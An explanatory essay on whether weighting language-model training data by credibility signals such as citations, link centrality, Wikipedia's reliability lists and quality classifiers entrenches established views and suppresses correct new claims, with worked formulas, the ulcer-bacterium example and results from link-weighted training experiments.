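# Does weighting AI training data by credibility entrench established views and suppress correct new ones?

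## What is credibility-weighted data curation, and how could it lock in established views?

Credibility-weighted data curation gives some documents more influence than others over what a language model learns, based on a measurable proxy for trustworthiness. This proxy, called a credibility signal, may be a count of citations or incoming links, a tally of readers' votes, or agreement with a reference work such as Wikipedia. Developers use these signals because the web holds far more text than anyone can check, and much of it is wrong or worthless. The worry is that most of these signals reflect what people already accept, so a claim that is true but new, little cited or unpopular loses influence along with false ones.

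A language model is a program that predicts text. It gets most of its information about the world from pretraining, the first and longest stage of its development. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes how developers train the network to predict the next token (a word-sized piece of text) in a training corpus of hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens from books, web pages, code repositories and archives. Given the words "The main cause of stomach ulcers is", the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the token that did follow gets a higher probability next time. Training doesn't check whether the sentence is true, so if those words are usually followed by "stress" in the corpus, the model learns to predict "stress".

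Even a corpus that nobody has deliberately weighted gives more weight to claims that people have written down more often.

Developers rarely train on raw web text. Most start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put at about 250 billion pages, with another 3 to 5 billion added each month. Much of this is boilerplate, error messages, spam and copies of other pages, and every token takes computing time to process. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds other reasons to filter, including harmful content, privacy and copyright. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules about length, symbols, repetition and language left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates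 left 9.7 billion, before any weighting by quality. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, dispute that filtering is necessary when computing power is ample, but developers usually do it.

### Four things a developer can do with a document

Albalak and colleagues break every selection method into two parts: a function that gives each document a score, and a rule that turns the score into a number of copies, which may be zero, one or several. Credibility weighting is the case where the score comes from a credibility signal. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that minimise

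$$L(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_i)\bigr]$$

where $x_i$ is a document, $p_\theta(x_i)$ is the probability the model gives to its text, and $w_i$ is the document's weight.

Removing a document sets its weight to zero. Whatever it claimed now reaches the model only if some other document repeats it.

Sampling a document less often gives it a weight between zero and one, so it still has some chance of being included. According to Albalak and colleagues, the developers of GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, compared each page's score with a random draw, so some low-scoring pages were kept. They used randomness because no set of examples covers every kind of good text, and a hard threshold would exclude whatever the examples had missed.

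Repeating a document raises its weight above one. One curve in *Olmo 3* discards the bottom 40% of documents by quality score and includes the top 5% seven times. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar step, which increases the model's exposure to "verified, high-value data". When the length of training is fixed, a developer who only promotes good sources still demotes the others, because repetition leaves less room for them.

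The remaining option is to keep the document and attach a label that names its source. The weight stays at one, and the task changes from predicting the text to predicting the text given the label. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's address at the start of each document. They train the model to predict only the document's own tokens, and they leave the addresses out for the last tenth of training so that the model also works without them. They reason that people adjust their reading to the source, whereas a language model treats all content as equivalent. *Taken out of context* (2023) notes that real training text contains mistaken, outdated or dishonest claims, and that a model can only tell these from accurate ones if it learns which sources are reliable. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for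 Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) also counts style and human preference as metadata, so a credibility score could itself serve as a label.

The effect of one curation operation can't be inferred from the effect of another, so labelling may not be the mildest treatment for an unpopular truth, even though it keeps the full text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally. Let $f$ be some measure of the trained model. The effect of removing document $z$ is $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$, where $\theta_{-z}$ are the parameters after training without $z$. The effect of reweighting it slightly, from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$, is described by the slope $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. An experiment that measures one of these quantities does not determine the other.

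### Citations, links and consensus

Citation signals count how often later works refer to an article. The count is informative because a specialist who cites an article spends some effort and risks a little reputation. But citations take years to build up, and part of the count reflects cumulative advantage, the tendency of work to be cited more because it has already been cited.

Link-based scores extend the same idea from scholarship to the whole web. A site's score may be its number of incoming links or its centrality, which measures how well connected it is in the network of links between sites. The developers of GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, combined links with votes. They collected pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, as Held explains in the Stanford lecture *Data, Data, and Data*.

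Consensus signals compare a document or its source with what some trusted group accepts. Wikipedia's editors keep a list of frequently discussed sources, and *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) uses the English version of that list as its ground truth. In March 2023 the list held 184 generally reliable web domains, 178 generally unreliable ones, 125 deprecated, 569 blacklisted, and 137 on which the editors had reached no consensus. To build a two-way classifier, the researchers merged the unreliable, deprecated and blacklisted domains into one category and left out the "no consensus" domains. That is a sensible choice for a two-way classifier, but it leaves no category for sources whose reliability is unsettled.

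A quality classifier is a looser example of credibility-weighted curation. It is a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble chosen examples of good text, usually Wikipedia, books and other edited prose. It measures similarity in wording rather than agreement in content, so it may accept a wrong claim written in the style of an encyclopaedia and reject a correct one written in forum slang.

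*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015) proposed rating a website by whether its facts are correct, with no penalty for stating few of them. The method infers which facts are correct from the sites themselves. It uses the estimated accuracy of the sites to judge their facts, then uses those judgments to update the accuracy estimates, and repeats this until both sets of estimates settle. If most sites share an error, a lone site that has it right may well be rated unreliable.

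All these signals also tend to rate sources or whole documents, although individual claims are what can be true or false. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites earlier work that describes this as a core limitation of giving each source one global rating, because a source's credibility depends on the topic.

### Do the signals measure truth or acceptance?

An established claim is one that most specialists or widely trusted sources accept at the time, and a heterodox claim contradicts an established one. Either kind can be true or false. In 1984, for example, most doctors blamed ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had just proposed that a bacterium caused most ulcers, and they were right.

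| Kind of claim | Example from 1984 | Ideal weighting | Weighting by acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established and true | Smoking causes lung cancer | Enough copies for the model to learn it firmly | Raises it |
| Established and false | Stress and acid are the main causes of ulcers | Keep it as a record of what people believed, with a date or source | Raises it |
| Heterodox and true | A bacterium causes most ulcers | Raise it well above its natural frequency, which is low | Lowers it |
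| Heterodox and false | Laetrile, an apricot-kernel extract, cures cancer | Lower it, but keep enough for the model to recognise and rebut it | Lowers it |

The rest of the argument is mostly about claims that are heterodox but true. These are the most common form of correct novelty, which means a true claim that is new or heterodox when developers assemble the corpus. Acceptance alone does not distinguish the claim about the bacterium from the claim about laetrile.

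Anyone who could reliably fill in the "ideal" column wouldn't need a signal. A more realistic ideal would weight claims by the evidence available at the time. That would have favoured Marshall and Warren, who had biopsies and cultures, over someone who had guessed right without evidence.

People who defend credibility signals can accept all of this. They argue that the signals pool the judgement of many people who had some reason to be careful, that false heterodox claims vastly outnumber true ones, and that no other guide to truth works as well for the same effort. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the main value of quality filtering to removing bad data at scale, a more modest aim than picking out the best. Information about the source is also likely to be the only way to catch some errors. Mohri and colleagues, who are critical of filtering, concede that one could construct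 harmful data out of non-factual text that looks identical to high-quality text. A filter that judges only style would miss such text, but one that uses information about its source might catch it.

Critics reply that the signals measure acceptance, which lags behind truth and also depends on fame, language, money, and who gets to write the reference works. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that quality filters often exclude whole communities and topics of discussion. On this view, a developer who calls the resulting score "quality" hides a judgement about whose text counts.

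Both sides agree that acceptance correlates with truth to some degree, but they disagree about how closely in the cases that matter. Weighting by acceptance should help a lot when specialists agree and the web is full of rumour. It is least reliable when a few specialists have recently found that the others are wrong, because acceptance still reflects earlier judgments.

### Four steps from a biased signal to a lasting loss

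For credibility weighting to suppress correct novelties, four things have to happen in sequence, and the sequence can break at any of them.

For credibility weighting to lock in established views, its signal has to favour established claims. It may not, because it rates documents and sources rather than individual claims. A heterodox claim in a leading journal benefits from the journal's standing. A filter that rated *The Lancet* highly would have kept Marshall and Warren's paper, which appeared there, but one that counted the paper's own citations in its first year might have dropped it.

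Next, some of the claims that the signal disfavours have to be true. Some almost certainly are, but it is harder to know how many, and whether they matter, because being cited, being important and being true are separate properties. A paper can be correct but uncited and unimportant, or famous and important but wrong.

For lock-in to occur, the model must then learn the disfavoured truths less well. Removing documents makes this likely if no others carry the claim, but critics quote the views they attack, and reviews mention minority positions. A model might therefore learn about the bacterial hypothesis from text that dismisses it. It could describe the hypothesis when asked but still give stress as the cause of ulcers. Weighting could lower the probability a model gives to a claim without removing its ability to describe it, though a modest cut in weight might affect neither.

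Finally, later stages may not repair the loss. Developers tune models further after pretraining and train new ones on newer text, and many models can search the web while answering. Access to the original evidence might lead a model to the correct minority view. But these stages won't repair the loss if they rely on the same signals, for instance if the search tool ranks pages by links and the people who rate the answers check them against Wikipedia.

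Because the steps come in sequence, their strengths multiply. If each of the four steps held for half of the claims that reached it, all four would hold for one claim in sixteen. This figure only illustrates the arithmetic, and whether any such loss is large depends on how it compares with the errors that filtering removes.

### A one-time loss and lock-in

Suppose all four steps hold for the bacterium, and a developer in 1984 trains a model that confidently gives stress as the cause. By the mid-1990s, specialists had accepted the bacterial explanation, and citations and textbooks had followed. A developer who used the same signals to assemble a new corpus then would get a model that gives the bacterium instead. The first model's error might have hurt people, but it lasted only until acceptance caught up and somebody trained a replacement. This is a one-time loss, however large, because the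 error does not perpetuate itself.

Lock-in is a state in which an established view persists because the system that selects evidence keeps favouring it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines the term for beliefs generally, as a "dominant and persistent position" in which the alternatives dwindle or vanish. Lock-in differs from a one-time loss because it requires feedback, in which the model's output re-enters the credibility signal or the training corpus.

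Credibility-weighted curation can lock in established views through the people who use the models. Qiu and colleagues describe how users consult a model and treat its answer as independent evidence, although the model learned part of that answer from users like them. The users therefore count their own belief twice and become more confident. The next model learns from these users, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle strengthens the belief only if users and model trust each other enough; otherwise the effect dies away. This account concerns conversations between people and chatbots, so applying it to curation requires assuming that people also write, cite and link according to what the model told them.

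Feedback can also run through the filter, without any users. Young (2025), in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, proposes using this loop to remove harmful content from a corpus. A model is trained on the corpus, scores every document in it, and removes those that fail. Its successor is trained on what is left and does the same. Because documents are removed and never added, the process eventually reaches a corpus from which the model removes nothing more. If each round removes a fraction $p$ of the remaining harmful text, then $(1-p)^n$ of the original harmful text is left after $n$ rounds.

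The same algebra applies if the filter removes documents that support a correct new idea instead of harmful text. If $p$ is 0.3, 70% of those documents remain after one round and about 17% after five. Young states that the end state guarantees only self-consistency, and a corpus can be consistent with the model it produced while both are wrong. Young also suggests a gentler version that lowers a document's weight instead of deleting it. A later model with better judgement could then raise the weight again, but it could not recover a deleted document.

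Young's calculation departs most from practice in holding the pool of documents fixed. Developers crawl the web again, and a claim with good evidence keeps attracting new papers, sites and converts. Whether the claim stays locked out depends on whether that support arrives faster than the loop removes it or discourages people from producing it. Qiu and colleagues name two forces that favor correction, human fact-checking and abilities that models acquire independently of human opinion, but leave open how these interact with the loop.

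## Which credibility signals already shape training data?

Different signals affect a web page at different stages on its way into a training corpus. If a small laboratory posts a surprising but correct result on its own website, a crawler has to fetch the page, several filters have to keep it, and a developer has to decide how often the model will train on it. Links matter most at the crawl. After that, nearly all the documented signals come from the page's wording.

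### How links steer the crawl

The pages in an average monthly crawl by Common Crawl link to more than 25 billion distinct addresses, several times as many as the crawler fetches, according to Nagel (2023), in *Common Crawl*. The organisation has to ration its fetching, and since 2017 it has done so by harmonic centrality. This score measures how easily someone following links could reach a site from the rest of the web. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, define it for a site $x$ as

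$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)}$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links that lead from site $y$ to site $x$. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, and a site two links away adds a half. If no path leads from $y$ to $x$, the distance is infinite and $y$ adds nothing.

An example web has five sites: a newspaper, a university, the laboratory and two blogs. Both blogs link to the newspaper, and the newspaper and the university link to each other. The first blog also links to the laboratory, which links to the university.

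| Site | Distance from the other sites | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1 from each blog and the university, 2 from the laboratory | 1 + 1 + 1 + ½ = 3.5 |
| University | 1 from the newspaper and the laboratory, 2 from each blog | 1 + 1 + ½ + ½ = 3 |
| Laboratory | 1 from the first blog, no path from the rest | 1 |
| Each blog | No path from any site | 0 |

If the second blog now links to the laboratory, the laboratory's score rises from 1 to 2. If the university adds a link instead, the score rises to 2.83, because the newspaper and the second blog can then reach the laboratory through the university. One link from a well-connected site is worth more than one from an obscure site, and the laboratory gains nothing by linking out. (Common Crawl prints the formula on its statistics page with the distances running outward, which would reward linking out. Boldi and Vigna count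 incoming paths.)

Common Crawl adopted the score largely as a defence against spam. PageRank, the measure on which Google's founders built their search engine, passes a share of each site's score along its links, and Common Crawl considers it easier to inflate with networks of fake pages than the score it chose. In October 2017 its crawler fetched 56 million pages from a spam cluster, 1.5% of that month's crawl. But the chosen score does not measure accuracy, since its formula takes no account of what a page claims.

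The ranking limits how many pages the crawler takes from each domain. Nagel's slides show that in 2022 the limit was 35 million addresses for the top domains and 1,000 for any domain that ranked below 64 million or that the crawler had not seen before. Allison (2024) asked on a public mailing list how the crawl was seeded (*URL seeds?*), and Nagel replied that the approach was the same apart from minor changes in weights and thresholds.

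These ceilings would barely affect the laboratory if its site has forty pages. They matter more for a large site with few incoming links, such as a regional archive.

These rankings also apply to domains, so an author's standing may matter less than the choice of host. In a 2021 ranking shown by Nagel, WordPress.com was 18th and Blogspot 24th, while Stanford University was 78th in another of his lists. A dissenter with a free blog therefore shares a higher rank than most universities have, as do unreliable authors on the same platform. But a high-ranking host doesn't guarantee that a blog will be crawled. The 2022 rules allowed at most 500,000 subdomains per domain, and Blogspot had about 5.2 million, so one crawl could reach no more than a tenth of its blogs.

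New pages do better than new sites. The crawler returns less and less often to pages that never change, which lets it concentrate on newly discovered and frequently changing ones (Common Crawl, 2026). A new site has to attract links first, and link rankings change slowly. The order of sites in one release correlated at 0.85 or more with the order about fifteen months later.

*The New York Times* and a growing number of other publishers tell Common Crawl not to crawl their sites. Common Crawl complies, which lowers the share of some widely trusted sources in its data.

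These choices affect many models. *How SEOs Are Using Common Crawl's Web Graph Data* (Burns, 2026) cites a Mozilla Foundation report in which 64% of 47 language models used at least one filtered version of the Common Crawl archive. Burns, who works for Common Crawl, also reasons that sites central to the web's link graph gain weight in training because the crawler visits them more often. Extra visits add weight when they capture new pages, but much less when they recapture old ones, because most developers remove duplicates.

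### Does centrality find useful pages?

For years nobody knew how well the ranking worked. In *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, a mailing-list thread started by Behrendt (2022), Nagel wrote that he felt unable to judge whether his ranks were better or worse than other published site rankings. Common Crawl needed scores for tens of millions of domains, and the alternatives covered only the top million.

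*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) has since compared the ranking with the scores that developers use to filter text. Ostendorff, who also works at Common Crawl, scored every document with ten small classifiers, six for general quality and four for topics such as science or medicine. The main sample held 3.01 million documents from 532,628 hosts (single web addresses such as blog.example.org), all from the crawl of February and March 2024. Ostendorff then simulated a crawler that could fetch only a tenth of the pages and had to choose which hosts to visit first.

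Visiting hosts in order of centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting them in random order, depending on the classifier. An ideal policy, given each host's share of high-scoring pages in advance, found 4 to 8 times as many. Ordering by centrality also narrowed the sample to pages from 223 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .org), compared with 422 under random order.

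Ostendorff traces part of this weak result to language. The classifier from DCLM, an open project that compares ways of filtering training data, gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts a median of 0.0005. Centrality also varies with language. The correlation between centrality and the DCLM score was −0.083 across all hosts, but 0.064 among English hosts alone.

The crawl that Common Crawl actually ran did not match page quality any better. Across 5.65 million hosts, the share of a host's known pages that the crawler had fetched correlated at −0.08 with the share of fetched pages that passed a quality filter. Ostendorff estimates that this one crawl did not fetch 58 million high-scoring pages whose addresses it already knew, assuming that the unfetched pages on a host are as good as the fetched ones. About 62% of the missing pages were on 6.5% of hosts, and among the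 hosts that a keyword search could label, news outlets and scholarly repositories stood out.

Ostendorff's remedy is to fetch three pages from each host, score them, and crawl the best-scoring hosts in full. In simulation this found up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same shallow depth. The choice of hosts would then depend on a classifier instead of links, and Ostendorff warns that the crawl could miss useful material on hosts whose first pages score badly.

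"High-scoring" here means that a classifier predicts a page will be useful for training. The study trained no models, unlike Craw4LLM, WebGraphMix and DCLM's own PageRank test, and it did not check whether any page was true. It found that ranking pages by links gives different results from ranking them with text classifiers, but it did not show which is closer to the truth. Whether the crawl includes the laboratory's page seems to depend more on chance and on how well linked its site is than on whether its ideas are new. A repository of orthodox papers can lose pages in the same way as one of heterodox papers.

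### From votes to resemblance

Early developers used human judgements more directly. Under GPT-2's three-upvote rule, a page needed only a handful of Reddit users to find it worth a click. Held points out that the rule also increased the share of genres popular on Reddit, such as news. The laboratory's page would have had a fair chance of inclusion, but only if somebody posted it there.

The rule produced about 10 billion tokens, too few for the next model. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish GPT-2's data from raw Common Crawl text, then ran it over Common Crawl and favoured the pages it classified as similar to GPT-2's data. A page without any votes could now be favoured if its vocabulary resembled that of pages that had received them.

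CCNet, a filtering system that researchers at Facebook published in 2019, used Wikipedia as the model of good text. It removed repeated paragraphs, identified each document's language, and measured how surprising the document looked to a small model trained on Wikipedia in that language. The model was a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. The measure was perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_{i-4},\ldots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

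Here $t_i$ is the $i$th word or word-piece of a document, and $N$ is the total number of them. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. A developer who follows the method strictly drops documents above a perplexity threshold set for their language. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* reports that the English text that remains is mostly third-person Standard American English in a neutral, semi-formal register. The model processes only four words at a time, so it can't follow an argument. The laboratory's new technical terms would raise the perplexity of its page a little, but the page's sentence structure would probably matter more.

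Most recent open corpora use a classifier, and the examples of good text used to train it have changed. DCLM's examples came from a collection of mostly AI-written answers to instructions and from popular posts in a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Hugging Face built its FineWeb-Edu corpus by prompting a Llama model to grade pages for educational value and training a smaller classifier to imitate the grades. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC combines several classifiers and sorts documents into five tiers.

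Meta used a signal closer to citation. For the first LLaMA model, in 2023, it trained a classifier to separate pages that Wikipedia cites as references from randomly chosen pages, and it discarded pages that did not resemble the references. A page could pass without being cited by Wikipedia. Meta mentions the same kind of classifier in its 2024 description of Llama 3.

These classifiers can disagree sharply. Across 462,494 documents in several languages, Ostendorff found a correlation of −0.46 between DCLM's score and Nemotron's quality score, though some of this probably reflects their opposite treatment of languages other than English. Such disagreement works against entrenching established views, because a page that one developer drops may rank highly with another. This protection weakens if developers converge on one classifier or rely on examples written by the same few AI models.

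### Whose writing the filters remove

Gururangan and colleagues, in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), tested a reconstruction of GPT-3's filter on articles from American high-school newspapers. The collection contained 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools in 1,329 postal areas, according to Held's lecture. The writers were of similar age and did a similar job, which made it easier to see what else affected the score. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas.

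Gururangan and colleagues also found that the filter's quality scores did not match the factual reliability of news sources or the award of literary prizes. This finding matters more than the social bias for the question of whether filtering suppresses true claims. It suggests that a filter of this type detects falsehood poorly, and it gives little reason to think that the filter would single out a heterodox claim written in ordinary professional prose.

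Two years later, in *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues studied the wider web. They collected 10.3 million self-descriptions from websites, extracted the writers' occupations, interests and locations, and ran ten quality and language filters over the pages. Some of the quality classifiers behaved like topic filters, keeping or dropping pages by subject regardless of how well they were written. Language filters missed English from some parts of the world. According to the later survey of human-centred models, CCNet's method also tends to lose minority dialects and languages with little online text, either because the software misidentifies the language or because the Wikipedia in that language is too small to serve as a standard.

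These audits measured whose writing the filters removed, not how many true claims were lost. This filtering can also remove true claims when the first people to notice something write in a style that the filter tends to reject. Plausible examples are patients who describe an unrecognised side effect on a forum and farmers who report a new crop disease in a regional variety of English. Such a filter is much less likely to exclude a professor with an unpopular theory.

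### Wikipedia's rules and Larry Sanger's objection

Wikipedia influences training both as an example of the text filters should keep and as training text itself. According to OpenAI's published mixture for GPT-3, training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. Wikipedia's editorial rules therefore have some influence on models whose developers never adopted them.

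Under Wikipedia's rules, editors should rely on published sources with a reputation for checking facts, and may not include original research, meaning conclusions that no reliable source has published. Under the neutrality policy, they should give each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, which Wikipedia calls due weight. The policy excludes views held by a tiny minority, except perhaps from a side article, even if they are true and an editor can prove them. A further guideline for medical topics recommends reviews and official guidance over single studies. Under these rules, an article on ulcers in 1984 would have given Marshall and Warren a sentence at most.

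Larry Sanger, a co-founder of Wikipedia who later became one of its best-known critics, argues that its neutrality policy is no longer neutral. In a 2020 essay, *Wikipedia Is Badly Biased*, he said the original policy told editors to present competing views so fairly that readers could not guess which one the editors held. The current policy warns against "false balance", which he thinks lets editors declare a winner. In 2025 he published nine proposals for reform, including abolishing source blacklists and allowing rival articles on the same subject.

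Defenders of the rules reply that equal space would mislead readers wherever the evidence is lopsided, as with vaccines and autism. They say that ratings depend on how sources check and correct what they publish, and that editors can reopen a rating. Their more basic argument is that anonymous volunteers cannot reliably judge new evidence, so an encyclopaedia should follow specialists and change when they do.

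That last reply is a good defence of an encyclopaedia. Sanger's examples come largely from politics, religion and alternative medicine, and they don't show that the views Wikipedia plays down are true. But even on this defence, Wikipedia will lag behind correct new ideas, which is acceptable because readers can look elsewhere for newer evidence. The defence doesn't apply when a developer uses Wikipedia to decide how much of that other evidence goes into a model's training data.

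### An explicit trust score

Few systems publish a formula for credibility. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DataRecycle*, give one for a tool that searches the web for figures and arranges them in a table. It weights sources after retrieval and has no role in training, but a developer could apply the same arithmetic to a corpus. One component, citation depth, rises with the number of references on a page:

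$$v_{\text{cite}} = \tanh\left(\frac{N_{\text{ext}} + 2N_{\text{acad}}}{5}\right)$$

$N_{\text{ext}}$ is the number of working links to other sites, and $N_{\text{acad}}$ is the number of academic references, which count double. The tanh function rises from 0 for a page with no links or references and levels off at 1, so the first few add the most. Five ordinary links give tanh(1), or about 0.76, and five academic references give tanh(2), or about 0.96.

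The full trust score combines citation depth with $v_{\text{dens}}$, the density of names and numbers in the text, and $v_{\text{obj}}$, which falls as the tone becomes more emotional:

$$T = \sigma(1.2\,v_{\text{cite}} + 3.0\,v_{\text{dens}} + 0.6\,v_{\text{obj}} - 1.2)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. Suppose that two pages both have a density of 0.2 and a perfectly neutral tone. Without references, the total inside the brackets is 0 and the trust score is 0.50. Five ordinary links raise it to 0.71, and five academic references to 0.76. If the page without references and the page with five ordinary links report different figures, the tool gives them about 41% and 59% of the weight.

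The formula counts the references a page gives, whereas a citation count measures the references it receives. This puts new work at less of a disadvantage, because the laboratory's page could get the highest score on the day it appears. The formula is also easy to exploit, because it does not test whether the references support the claim, so an author can raise a false page's score by adding links. Liu and colleagues describe the score as a heuristic, not a probability that a claim is correct.

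The greater risk to a lone correct source comes from adding up the trust scores of the sources that disagree with it. In one illustration, three sources with scores of 0.8 agree on one figure, and a fourth, with a score of 0.2, reports another. The fourth source would hold 25% of the weight if all were counted equally, but the scores cut its share to about 8%. The sum isn't discounted for the possibility that the three copied from each other. The tool still displays the minority figure with a link to its source, but a corpus that applied the same weights would leave no such trace for the reader.

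### What developers disclose

OpenAI published the proportions of GPT-3's training mixture in 2020. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Anthropic mentions deduplication and classification in its 2025 system cards, and Google mentions quality filtering in its 2025 model cards, but neither company gives the weights of its data sources. In its 2025 template for public summaries of training data, the European Commission asks large developers to list the domains from which they scraped the most text, but not to state how much each domain counted in training.

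Open projects disclose more. *Olmo 3*, for example, publishes its curve for repeating high-scoring documents. Held, who worked on the data for Llama 3 and 4, says most developers of open models set the proportions of their sources by rules of thumb, based on each source's size or their own beliefs about its quality. Academic prestige may well influence those beliefs, but a mixture table shows only the resulting percentages.

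Direct weighting by scholarly citation, in which a paper with a thousand citations counts for more than one with ten, is little documented. Ostendorff's review of filtering for large web corpora describes signals computed only from the text. The only exceptions it names that relate to the web's link structure are lists of blocked domains and links shared on social media. The leading laboratories may use citation counts privately, but their silence is not evidence that they do. The publicly documented ways that citations influence a corpus are mostly indirect. For example, Wikipedia's editors may prefer a much-cited review to a new study, and links to a university raise the limit on how many of its pages Common Crawl will fetch.

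## What happens to a model when its data are weighted by links?

No one appears to have published an experiment that trained a language model on a corpus weighted by scholarly citations and then checked which true claims the model failed to learn. The closest evidence comes from links between websites. Three research groups have selected web text by its links, trained otherwise identical models on the selections, and compared the models' test scores. Favouring the best-linked pages did not on its own raise the average score in any of these experiments.

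### Betweenness and Katz centrality

Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Hubs or Fringes*, tested two alternatives to the harmonic centrality that Common Crawl uses. Betweenness centrality counts how often a site lies on the shortest path between two others:

$$B(x) = \sum_{y,\,z} \frac{n_x(y,z)}{n(y,z)}$$

The sum covers every pair of other sites $y$ and $z$ with a path from $y$ to $z$. $n(y,z)$ is the number of shortest paths from $y$ to $z$, and $n_x(y,z)$ is the number of those that pass through $x$. If a pair has two shortest paths and one passes through $x$, that pair adds a half to the score.

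Katz centrality gives every site a small fixed score, then adds a share of the score of each site that links to it:

$$K(x) = \tau + \eta \sum_{y \to x} K(y)$$

The sum covers every site $y$ that links to $x$, $\tau$ is the fixed score, and $\eta$ is the share of a site's score passed along each link. The scores converge only if $\eta$ is small enough. A link from a high-scoring site raises $x$'s score more than a link from a low-scoring one, and a site's influence shrinks with each further link.

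The five-site web from the discussion of crawling shows the difference. Both blogs link to the newspaper, the newspaper and the university link to each other, the first blog links to the laboratory, and the laboratory links to the university. With $\eta$ = ½ and $\tau$ = 1, the scores are:

| Site | Betweenness | Katz |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 1.5 | 3.83 |
| University | 1 | 3.67 |
| Laboratory | 0.5 | 1.5 |
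| Each blog | 0 | 1 |

The laboratory gets its half point because the first blog has two equally short paths to the university, one through the laboratory and one through the newspaper. If the laboratory stopped linking to the university, its betweenness would fall to zero. So linking out can raise a site's betweenness but not its harmonic centrality.

High betweenness is a poor guide to trustworthiness. In the Common Crawl graph that Badoni and colleagues used, Facebook, Google, YouTube and Instagram had the highest betweenness. English Wikipedia ranked tenth, behind toptohigh.com and articlement.com. The sample pages from those two sites were an article on business marketing and a promotion for a Denver-to-Vail shuttle service. The lowest-scoring hosts included a personal poetry site, a job advertisement and the raffle rules of a Canadian service club. An experiment that favours central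 hosts therefore tests the effect of being well connected, which only partly overlaps with credibility.

### Training on the centre, the edge or both

The graph had 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links between them. Badoni and colleagues' method, WebGraphMix, gave each document the score of its host and drew training sets from the most central hosts, the least central hosts, or a mixture. They trained models with 412 million parameters on about 8.2 billion tokens and models with 1.4 billion parameters on about 28 billion. Models of the same size differed only in their training documents and had the same architecture, training settings and total number of tokens.

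They tested each model on 23 tasks covering school science, trivia, common sense, reading comprehension and symbol manipulation. The comparison models learned from documents chosen at random, by DCLM's quality classifier, by a close relative of PageRank called eigenvector centrality, or by WebOrganizer, a method that tunes the mixture of topics and formats using 512 small trial models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the larger size. Jeopardy, a set of trivia questions, is one of the six knowledge tasks.

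| Documents chosen by | All 23 tasks | Knowledge | Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 39.8 | 34.2 | 15.3 |
| PageRank-style score, highest | 39.6 | 34.8 | 15.0 |
| Betweenness, highest | 39.4 | 33.9 | 10.1 |
| Betweenness, lowest | 40.0 | 35.4 | 14.5 |
| Katz, highest | 39.2 | 34.4 | 12.0 |
| Katz, lowest | 40.5 | 35.3 | 16.5 |
| Betweenness, half highest and half lowest | 41.4 | 35.4 | 13.0 |
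| Quality classifier | 42.3 | 38.9 | 26.8 |
| Quality classifier with the half-and-half mixture | 43.8 | 39.7 | 27.1 |

WebOrganizer reached 42.1% alone and 43.4% with the quality classifier, so the best mixture matched a method that costs far more computing time.

Badoni and colleagues suggest that central hosts teach patterns that a model can reuse across subjects, while peripheral hosts hold specialised facts. One result fits the claim about peripheral hosts. The model trained on the hosts with the highest betweenness answered about a third fewer Jeopardy questions correctly than the model trained on random documents. If the pattern is real, weighting by links makes a model lose some obscure facts, and a correct new claim is also obscure when it first appears. But an obscure fact usually contradicts nobody. The name of a minor composer's second opera may be on only three websites, and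 a developer who loses it makes the model less knowledgeable without taking a side in any dispute.

The half-and-half mixture is harder to explain in this way, because it did worse than random selection on Jeopardy while doing better on average.

### PageRank bands and crawling by incoming links

*DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, reports the oldest of the three tests. Its researchers sorted a filtered web corpus into five equal bands by the PageRank of each document's host and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on each band. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, the bands scored between 26.1 and 27.3. A random sample from all five scored 27.8. In a related comparison, the top fifth by PageRank scored 26.1, the unselected corpus 27.5, and the text chosen by the researchers' best classifier 30.2.

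Even the best band did worse than the mixture, which suggests that restricting a corpus to one level of connectedness hurts performance whichever level is chosen. Ostendorff's alternative explanation is that PageRank does rise with classifier scores among hosts that share a top-level domain, but ranking all domains together can hide this. Nobody has trained a model to test whether ranking within each top-level domain would help.

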